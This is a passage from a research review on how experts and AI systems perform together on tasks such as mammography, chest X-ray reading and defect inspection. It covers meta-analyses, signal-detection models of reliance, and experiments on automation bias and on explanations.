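With assistance, the mid-level radiologists went from almost seven points below the AI to 3.5 points above it, and the seniors finished two points above it. There were only two radiologists at each level, so one unusually good reader could produce either lead. A task with several categories also leaves more room for improvement than a yes/no task, because a reader who doubts the AI's grade can choose among several others.

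The juniors improved most but were the only group that did not outperform the AI. In the Korean study, too, the general radiologists improved about twice as much as the breast specialists, but their performance remained further from the AI's. Less experienced readers can gain more by following an algorithm, but they have less to add to it. A hospital may therefore see the largest improvement when less experienced doctors use an AI, but have a better chance of outperforming the AI with experienced ones.

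### Reviews of many studies

The experiments above are not a random sample, so the share of wins among them doesn't show how often teams win in general. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinicians and the AI working alone less often than expected. That agrees with the average result Vaccaro and colleagues found across many fields.

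Liu and colleagues also found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two worked in sequence. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, reports higher sensitivity both when radiologists saw the AI's marks from the start and when they saw them only after their own reading, but the studies did not allow a direct comparison of the two. Four of the five studies that reported false alarms per scan found more with AI.

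A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covers 140 studies published up to October 2025. Most report benefits for teams, particularly in diagnosis, but they define effectiveness in different ways and mostly measure short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A team can benefit in this sense and still score well below the AI alone, as happened with the radiologists who read the brain tumour scans.

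### How imaging AI compares with specialists on its own

In controlled tests of a single task, specialised imaging systems now usually match or beat the average specialist. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a systematic review of sixteen mammography studies. In reader studies, AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on ordinary mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists, and 0.90 on tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, compared with 0.79 for radiologists. But when researchers compared AI with the original readings of consecutive women in screening programmes, the two performed about equally, perhaps because radiologists at work often have earlier images and the patient's history.

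The AI's lead is also smaller over the most experienced readers. In the Singapore study, the AI had an AUC of 0.93 and consultant radiologists had 0.90. The article describes the AI as significantly better, but the reported P value of 0.21 means that the difference could easily be due to chance. In the BI-RADS study, the mammography AI outperformed unassisted senior readers by less than two points.

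Results in pathology are similar. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (2025) compares an AI with four experienced pathologists on 100 skin tumours. The AI distinguished Spitz tumours, which can resemble melanoma, from ordinary melanomas with 89% accuracy, while the pathologists averaged 77%. The difference from the AI was statistically significant for only one of the four pathologists. On the harder task of predicting a Spitz tumour's genetic change, the AI reached 52% and the pathologists 35%.

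Some comparisons favour the AI because it was trained to answer a slightly different question. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes BRAVE, a system that predicts from a biopsy whether the whole tumour, once removed, will test positive for proteins that guide treatment. BRAVE had a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, against 71.8% for pathologists' routine biopsy results, although the pathologists also had special stains for those proteins. BRAVE was trained on the results from surgery, while the pathologists were reporting on the biopsy, which samples only part of the tumour. A pathologist can therefore describe the sample correctly and still be counted as wrong about the tumour.

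A system can answer one yes/no question accurately and still be unable to replace a radiologist. MSK-LLaVA detected fractures about as well as the doctors it assisted, but when radiologists checked 100 of its full reports on other patients, they accepted only 57 without changes. Nineteen needed major revision or were unacceptable, including some that missed a fracture.

Specialisation still matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues gave the same fracture examinations to seven other models that can describe images, some general-purpose and some medical. These models had F1 scores between 8% and 43%, compared with 93% for MSK-LLaVA. All seven had downloadable weights, because hospital policy did not allow patients' X-rays to leave the hospital's network. The test therefore excluded the strongest general-purpose models, which run only on their developers' servers.

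## Does a more accurate algorithm make a better team?

A more accurate algorithm usually makes the team more accurate too, but the algorithm's own accuracy tends to rise faster. Suppose a factory replaces a classifier that is 85% accurate with one that is 93% accurate, and the inspectors who use the classifier improve from 88% to 91%. The team has gone from three points ahead of its classifier to two points behind, even though it is more accurate than before.

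### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, an AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers and extracted 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code.

To pool such different results, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. If inspectors' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.5 would mean the team scored 5 points lower than what it was compared with. The table gives the pooled values with 95% confidence intervals.

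| Comparisons | Team against human alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI stronger alone | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Human stronger alone | same comparison as on the right | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

When the AI was stronger than the human, people improved more with its help, but the team performed much worse than the AI alone. When the human was stronger, the team outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. The seven clinical settings that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed split the same way.

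The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends on which pairings researchers tested. With the same two subgroup values, the average would be zero if the human were stronger in about 54% of comparisons. The team's g against the better of the human and the AI alone also varied by task, from −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as inspectors and radiologists do, to +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive value could be due to chance.

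Vaccaro and colleagues single out one study in which the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the human's changed. The study used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

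The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the hotel reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird team beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. For the hotel reviews, there is a simpler explanation. People who are right 55% of the time on a two-way choice are barely better than guessing, so they have little to contribute. If their errors were independent of the AI's and half the reviews were fake, the formula for the best combination of two judges would give about 73.4%, less than half a point above the AI alone. The hotel team could therefore gain very little by departing from the AI's answers, and could lose much more.

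### Is the test too strict?

Beating the better of the human and the AI is by definition harder than beating the human alone, and a team that follows a stronger AI only some of the time can be expected to score between the two. Chance also raises this stricter baseline slightly, because when a human and an AI are equally good, whichever happens to score higher in the experiment becomes the standard for the team.

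Still, the way the comparison is constructed can't alone explain the results. If teams always scored between their two members, they would also lose when the human was the stronger one, but in those comparisons they beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that any preference among journals for positive results should have raised the average, so it is unlikely to explain a negative one.

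Another objection is that comparing average scores misses the benefit of having people catch rare but serious errors. One referee, whose comments on an early draft appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved for this reason. The referee thought collaboration was unlikely to improve average performance because either the human or the AI usually dominates on average. This is a good reason to count serious errors separately, but adding people may not reduce them. For example, the factory workers with heatmaps beat the Siemens classifier on average without letting fewer defective boards through.

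The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. The pooled g against the better party was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither value is clearly different from zero, and the difference between them is also uncertain. No study directly compared the two conditions, so other features of the studies may explain any difference. An inspector with 14 years in the job has had more practice than anyone in a 30-case experiment, although factories and clinics don't always find out which of their decisions were wrong.

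### Has newer AI changed the result?

The meta-analysis covers experiments only up to June 2023, when few had used large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built AI agents that search for newer experiments, select those that qualify, extract the numbers and update the averages. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

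Teams again beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61) and fell short of the human or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This shortfall looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap and the two sets of studies involve different tasks, so the difference is not evidence that teams have got worse. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

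Only 171 (9%) of the 1,955 comparisons in the update include a score for the AI alone, so there is far more evidence that people improve with AI than that teams do worse than the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers. A checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers sampled.

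The update is less informative about defect detection and medical imaging than its size suggests, because it covers only generative AI and excludes conventional image classifiers like the ones in the Siemens and X-ray experiments. The earlier meta-analysis and the individual imaging studies are still the most relevant evidence on those classifiers.

### A laboratory test with a known best score

A meta-analysis can show that teams perform worse than the AI, but not how well they could have performed with the same information. Bartlett and McCarley designed a task that let them calculate this. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in a picture. The split was always close to 52% against 48%, so the task was difficult but possible. For half of the test images, participants received advice from a simulated aid that they knew was right 93% of the time.

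They ran the experiment three times, with 113 people in all. In the first version, the aid gave its answer and a number showing how strong its evidence was. The second version left out the number, and the third restored it and added points for correct answers. Everyone had 100 practice images before the test and learned after each image whether they had been right, feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most studies.

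In the first version, with "orange" as the signal, participants on their own had a hit rate (sensitivity) of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14. With the aid, the hit rate rose to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.10. The table lists the corresponding d′ values and shares of correct answers.

| | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Human with aid | 2.6 | 90% |
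| Aid alone | 3.0 | 93% |
| Best possible team | 3.6 | 96% |

The aid reduced participants' mistakes from 16 to 10 per 100 images. But they would have made only 7 by copying the aid every time, and about 4 by making ideal use of both its judgments and their own. The other two versions gave almost the same result.

The number for the strength of the evidence seems to have made no difference, though it should have helped. Participants' d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two versions with the number and by 0.55 in the version without it. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) reports further experiments that presented the aid's evidence in formats including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. Participants used the evidence inefficiently in every format.

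### Which rule were people following?

Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants with seven rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's. Each rule predicts the team's d′ from the d′ of its two members. The last column shows how far the prediction was above or below what participants achieved, averaged over all three versions.

| Rule | How the team reaches its answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
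|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the two judges' evidence, weighted by how good each judge is | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Adds the evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Ideal thresholds | The person changes their own threshold by the right amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| One is enough | Answers "orange" if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | The better judge settles every case | +0.29 |
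| Probability matching | The person follows the aid in 93% of cases, matching its accuracy | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Chance settles each disagreement | −0.27 |

Participants did worse than they would have by following the "best decides" rule, which for most of them would have meant copying the aid. They did better than if they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid. Probability matching came closest to their actual performance, so it may be useful for roughly forecasting a team's score.

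However, it does not describe how people reached their answers. Someone who follows an aid in 93% of cases hardly ever contradicts it, but these participants did so much more often. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted more flexible models, two did about equally well. In one, people change their threshold after each answer from the aid, as under "ideal thresholds", but only by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations in each direction, when the ideal was about 1.2. In the other, each person defers to the aid at a fixed personal rate. This model fitted only if the rates were spread evenly between never and always, which Bartlett and McCarley thought less plausible.

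Both models may be partly right. *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) tested them on decisions about numerical readings. A mixture of the two explained the decisions best, with people sometimes adjusting their threshold too little and sometimes simply accepting the aid's answer.

People may do even worse with realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Three experiments varied the timing of the advice, how certain participants could be about what to look for, and how often a knife was present, but performance was closest to the coin-flip rule in all three. Results were similar for face recognition. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance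 in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people consistently scored below the recognition system assisting them.

If a coin flip settles every disagreement, the team's accuracy is the average of the human's and the AI's. A team whose inspector is right 84% of the time would be 87% accurate with a 90% accurate classifier and 90% accurate with a 96% accurate one. The better classifier raises the team's accuracy by three points, but the team's deficit relative to the AI alone grows from three points to six.

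### Aids that are right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time

Unlike the experiments so far, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) varied the aid's accuracy. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance, while a 60% aid did not. But people came close to the best score possible with the 60% aid and fell well short of the best possible with the better ones. Bartlett explains in the thesis that the best thing to do with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who give every aid too little weight will be about right when the aid is bad, even if they aren't using it skilfully.

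*Leaving money on the table* (2026) confirmed the finding with 127 participants and also varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their reliance enough as the aid improved or the task became harder.

A calculation shows how this could turn a team's lead into a deficit. Suppose an inspector with a d′ of 2 works with an aid that only answers yes or no, half of the boards are defective, and the two make independent errors. By the formula in *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table*, the inspector should then move their threshold towards the aid's answer by

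ideal shift = ln(a/(1 − a))/d′

where *a* is the aid's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. The last two columns of the table are for an inspector who moves only half as far as that, roughly as the participants in the dot experiments did.

| Aid alone | Ideal shift | Team with ideal shift | Team with half the shift | Half-shift team's lead over aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 84.6% | 84.5% | +24.5 points |
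| 85% | 0.87 | 90.7% | 89.3% | +4.3 points |
| 96% | 1.59 | 96.6% | 94.8% | −1.2 points |

The same habit lowers the team's score by a tenth of a point with the worst aid and almost two points with the best. The half-shifting team gets better with every improvement in the aid, but the aid alone does better than the team once its accuracy passes about 92.5%. With real people, this may happen at a lower aid accuracy. With a 93% aid, this calculation gives a team score just under 93%, while the participants in the dot experiments scored about 90%.

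An inspector who always made the ideal shift would never be less accurate than the aid, but could beat a 96%-accurate aid by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### When the human and the AI share evidence

These calculations treat the person's errors and the AI's as independent. Kong and colleagues drop that assumption in a November 2026 model, which groups the possible pairings by whether the team, the human alone or the AI alone does best.

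Each judge in the model has a number of equally informative cues. A judge's capability, τ, is proportional to the number of cues and equals half the square of d′. An inspector who is right 84% of the time has a τ of 2. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. Awareness is the extent to which the human allows for this overlap, and trust is the weight they give the AI's evidence relative to the weight it deserves.

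The main results are for people who ignore the overlap completely. They add the AI's evidence to their own as though all of it were new, and so count the shared cues twice. With full trust, the team's accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (τ_H + τ_A)/√(2(τ_H + τ_A + 2λτ_A))

and H and A stand for the human and the AI. The term 2λτ_A is the penalty for double counting. Without it, the expression reduces to the formula for two independent judges. The AI alone is more accurate than the team once

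τ_A > τ_H × (1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ)

If the inspector who is right 84% of the time already has half of the AI's cues, the fraction on the right is about 1.62. The AI alone is then more accurate than the team when its capability exceeds 1.62 times the inspector's, or about 3.24, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%. The inspector reaches 86.4% with an 80% accurate AI, about six points more than the AI alone, but 91.0% with a 92.1% accurate AI, about one point less than the AI alone. At 92.1%, the AI has all of the inspector's cues as well as its own, and the model allows no higher AI accuracy at this overlap.

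Double counting reduces accuracy only slightly in this example. When the AI draws level at 89.8%, an inspector who allowed for the overlap correctly would score only about 0.4 points higher. A large overlap is more harmful, mainly because the AI then adds little new information. The table shows the AI accuracies at which each option is best for the same inspector, still assuming full trust and no allowance for overlap.

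| Overlap | Human alone best | Team best | AI alone best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | always | never |
| 50% | never | below 89.8% | above 89.8% |
| 90% | below 81.4% | 81.4% to 85.0% | above 85.0% |

At 90% overlap, a better AI can make the team worse. If the AI improves from guessing to being right 70% of the time, the inspector's assisted accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.1%, because the inspector has already counted most of the AI's evidence. Beyond that point, each improvement in the AI helps the team. In this model, then, a better algorithm makes a worse team only when the AI is weak and has hardly any evidence of its own.

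Trust affects both boundaries. An inspector who gives the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserves, the value Kong and colleagues later estimated from data, benefits less from a good AI. At 50% overlap, the AI alone then beats the team once its accuracy reaches about 87%, instead of 90%. Even with no overlap, it beats the team from about 94%. But low trust also limits the harm from a weak AI whose evidence mostly overlaps with the inspector's. At 90% overlap, the AI makes the inspector worse only if its accuracy is below about 71%, compared with 81% under full trust.

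### A test on quiz questions

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw a language model's response and answered again. They were randomly assigned either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

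| | AI alone | Team | Team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | −3.3 points |

Workers scored 61.2% before they saw any AI response, so both models helped them a great deal. Working with GPT-4o produced a better team than working with Llama, by 5.6 points, but GPT-4o alone was 9.7 points more accurate than Llama alone. The team's small lead over Llama could be due to chance, while its deficit to GPT-4o is statistically significant. Because the assignment was random, this is more direct evidence than the meta-analysis can offer that raising the AI's accuracy improves a team but removes its lead over the AI.

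The deficit arose mainly because workers trusted the AI too little. Overlap was small, at about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. The data ruled out the assumption that workers ignored the overlap entirely, but could not show how much of it they took into account. When workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers ended up with its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's score from 85.1% to 87.7%, still just below GPT-4o alone. For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, who could read the AI's reasoning and presumably noticed some of its mistakes.

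Nobody has fitted this model to imaging data. Kong and colleagues mention radiologists reading X-rays as a possible next application, and the Collab-CXR dataset contains all the data needed to fit it. The overlap may well be larger in imaging than in the quiz, because the radiologist and the classifier look at the same picture. Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of people and neural networks on photographs, which in this model would mean an overlap of about 40% for two equally accurate judges. The highest overlap in the quiz was about 20%, for mathematics questions. If X-rays resemble the photographs, a classifier would overtake its radiologists at a lower accuracy than the quiz results suggest, provided the radiologists trusted it to the same degree.

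## Why do assisted experts fall short of the algorithm, and what narrows the gap?

Assisted experts fall short of the algorithm because they overrule too many of its correct outputs (under-reliance, or automation neglect). They also accept many of its wrong outputs (over-reliance, or automation bias). Accepting wrong outputs cannot by itself put them below the algorithm, since someone who accepted every output would get the same score, but it means they miss corrections that could have lifted them above it.

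A remedy for under-reliance can easily make over-reliance worse. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 boards, and an inspector overrules 90 of the correct outputs and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. The team is right on 860 boards, 40 fewer than the classifier. If the factory persuades the inspector to trust the classifier more, and both kinds of override fall by half, the inspector overrules only 45 correct outputs but also corrects only 25 errors. The team improves to 880, still 20 below the classifier. Halving the overrides again would halve the gap but not close it. In a team already ahead of its classifier, the same advice would shrink the lead. A team that trails its classifier can overtake it only if inspectors get better at choosing which outputs to overrule.

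### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The experiment behind the Collab-CXR dataset provides unusually detailed evidence that experts under-rely on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that before starting, the radiologists read about how the AI had performed compared with other radiologists and saw 50 examples of its output. Only 16% said in the closing survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so simple distrust is unlikely to explain the results.

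The main analysis covers two broad findings: an abnormality of the heart or central chest, and an opacity in the lungs. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's output with the radiologists' own probability estimates raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI's output lacked.

Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's output helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when the AI's probability was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

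Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add another mistake to their model, the double counting of shared evidence that Kong and colleagues also describe. In the model, a radiologist's final judgement is

log odds = d × (log odds from own reading) + b × (evidence from the AI)

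An ideal decision-maker gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own reading (*d*), and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to that reading. In the version of the model that best fits the data, *b* is smaller than *d*, which means the radiologists under-rely on the AI. They also ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

A made-up case shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%. The AI gives an output that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. But among patients whose X-rays look like this one to the radiologist, the output is only 1.5 times as common in those with pneumonia, because the AI is mostly reacting to a shadow the radiologist has already considered.

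| How the radiologist treats the AI's output | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Full weight, allowing for overlap (correct) | 27% |
| Half weight, allowing for overlap | 23% |
| Half weight, ignoring overlap | 33% |
| Full weight, ignoring overlap | 50% |

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight and ignores the overlap estimates 33%, about six points too high. A training course that persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight but did not mention the overlap would make the diagnosis worse, because the estimate would rise to 50%, which is 23 points too high.

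Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's may also explain why middling AI outputs did harm. Suppose the AI typically assigns old scars a 40% probability of disease. A radiologist who has already recognised a scar learns nothing new from that figure, but if they treat it as new evidence, they become more suspicious of a healthy patient.

The results held up when Agarwal and colleagues changed how they defined the correct answers, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. However, the AI was an academic system from 2019, and radiologists might weigh a better-known or more accurate one differently. The underweighting does not seem to depend on the AI stating a probability, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports it in an experiment where the AI only made a recommendation.

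### Knowing how reliable one's own judgement is

To decide when to defer to an AI, experts need some idea of how often they are right without it. Martin measured this calibration in the Collab-CXR data by comparing each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy, where a smaller gap means better calibration.

Across 15 findings, AI assistance raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. This tiny gain does not contradict the original analysis, which found no average benefit using a different measure on two broad findings. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI than others of similar accuracy, while those whose unassisted accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained about 0.7 points less than others with similar calibration.

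Overconfident radiologists probably keep their own answer too often when the AI disagrees, but the evidence for this is fragile. The association between radiologists' calibration and their benefit from AI lost statistical significance when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or only readings with a clinical history. It is also only an association, and nobody has shown that teaching radiologists to judge their own reliability would raise their assisted accuracy.

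### When others can see how often a worker follows the AI

People may also overrule an AI because they worry about how following it would look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort 50 distorted photographs each with an AI's help. The photographs and the AI came from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Workers chose an answer, then saw the AI's, and could switch if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

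A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and better scores raised their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy. For two thirds of the workers, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and those workers knew this in advance.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
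| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who reached the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible did not choose more carefully when to switch. Almog simulated workers in the hidden group randomly cancelling 14% of their switches, and the resulting loss of accuracy was almost the same as the observed loss.

The effect appeared even though all the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not help either. Their worry had some basis, because when some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

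Visibility explains only part of the under-reliance. Workers whose switching was visible finished 8.6 points below the AI, and the gap was about a third smaller when nobody could see it. These were online workers sorting everyday photographs, so the result may not apply to inspectors or radiologists. Still, a factory that shows supervisors how often each inspector agrees with the classifier could create the same pressure to disagree.

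### Following an AI that is wrong

Experienced readers using AI also miss diseases they would have found alone. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers picked the cases to include 28 real errors by the AI: 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

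On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers working alone had wrongly flagged most of these cases, so the images evidently look suspicious to people too. The AI scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it without AI and only two with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

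Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort. The difference is only about 6%, however, so readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

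The 32-point drop measures how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, not how often it misses one in a clinic, where it is wrong far less than half the time. All readers used the AI in the second session, and they had little experience with such systems. With more practice, they might have learned when to doubt it, or come to rely on it more.

Changing where readers look can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. However, concentrating on the areas an AI marks is harmful when the cancer is somewhere else.

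Experience only partly protects experts against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

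Experts may cope better than inexperienced readers with false alarms in particular. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI marked bulges in brain blood vessels that were not there. The share of these cases that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. An expert can check the specific place that a false mark points to, but has no such prompt when the AI misses something.

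The Nottingham researchers advise manufacturers to set thresholds that avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But readers took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 34 seconds for cases with at least four and 25 seconds for cases with none. Inexperienced readers may also believe the additional marks. Another approach, selective prediction, withholds the AI's advice when its confidence is low. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduces the harm from wrong advice overall but increases the number of missed diagnoses.

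People also defer to other people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares radiologists' second opinions after a first opinion from an AI or from a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the radiologists also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (81% compared with 85%) because the AI produced more false alarms at the threshold used.

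### Do explanations help people choose?

A good explanation should help people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Heatmaps helped with both in the Siemens factory, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations across the experiments they pooled. A study of chest X-rays suggests why the results differ.

For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images. The AI suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and the researchers chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Participants saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

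Written explanations made participants rely too much on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the formats.

Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. An explanation can describe an image accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis.

| | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
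|---|---|---|
| Explanation more correct | Helps people accept it | Misleads people into accepting it |
| Explanation less correct | Makes people doubt it | Helps people notice the error |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants tended to agree because the explanation was good. More accurate explanations could therefore increase over-reliance if the AI itself is no more accurate. People benefit from explanations that are visibly worse when the AI is wrong.

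An experiment in Milan produced a more favourable result for heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists graded 200 mammograms alone, then with AI suggestions, and finally with suggestions and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one grade. The radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 36% of cases without a heatmap and 18% with one when it appeared before they had made their own decision. When it appeared after their first decision, they wrongly changed their answer in 34% and 17% of cases respectively.

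This probably overstates how well heatmaps expose real errors. The researchers changed the suggested grade, but the heatmap presumably still reflected the network's original finding, so the two may not have matched. When a network is itself wrong, the heatmap highlights whatever led to the error and may make the error more convincing. The heatmap session also came last, after the radiologists had already seen the images twice.

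The Siemens heatmaps were easier to check than those in the chest X-ray study, because workers had a reference picture. The chest X-ray heatmaps could also indicate only a broad region, because the network divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid before making its decision.

Whether a heatmap helps a doctor catch the AI's mistake also depends on the kind of error. A doctor may agree that the highlighted region is abnormal but still have to work out which disease caused it. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a visible opacity could be fluid, pus or blood, and that a history of coughing may help to distinguish them. A heatmap over the opacity is correct in all three cases, so the doctor cannot tell from it that the AI has named the wrong one.

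Only a direct test could show which of these differences mattered most. Such a test could give the same inspectors precise and coarse heatmaps for the same boards, with and without the reference picture.

### Telling experts how they compare with the AI

If experts underestimate an AI, an obvious remedy is to show them its track record. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. They used biopsy results as the correct answers.

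In Study 1, the radiologists judged 75 scans alone, then saw the AI's answer and its outline of any suspected tumour, and decided again. In Study 2, at least 30 days later, they saw the Study 1 accuracy of the AI, of themselves alone and of themselves with the AI's help, and had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then judged 100 scans, including 50 from Study 1, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

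| Accuracy | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63.2% | – |
| Assisted radiologists | 66.2% | 69.6% |
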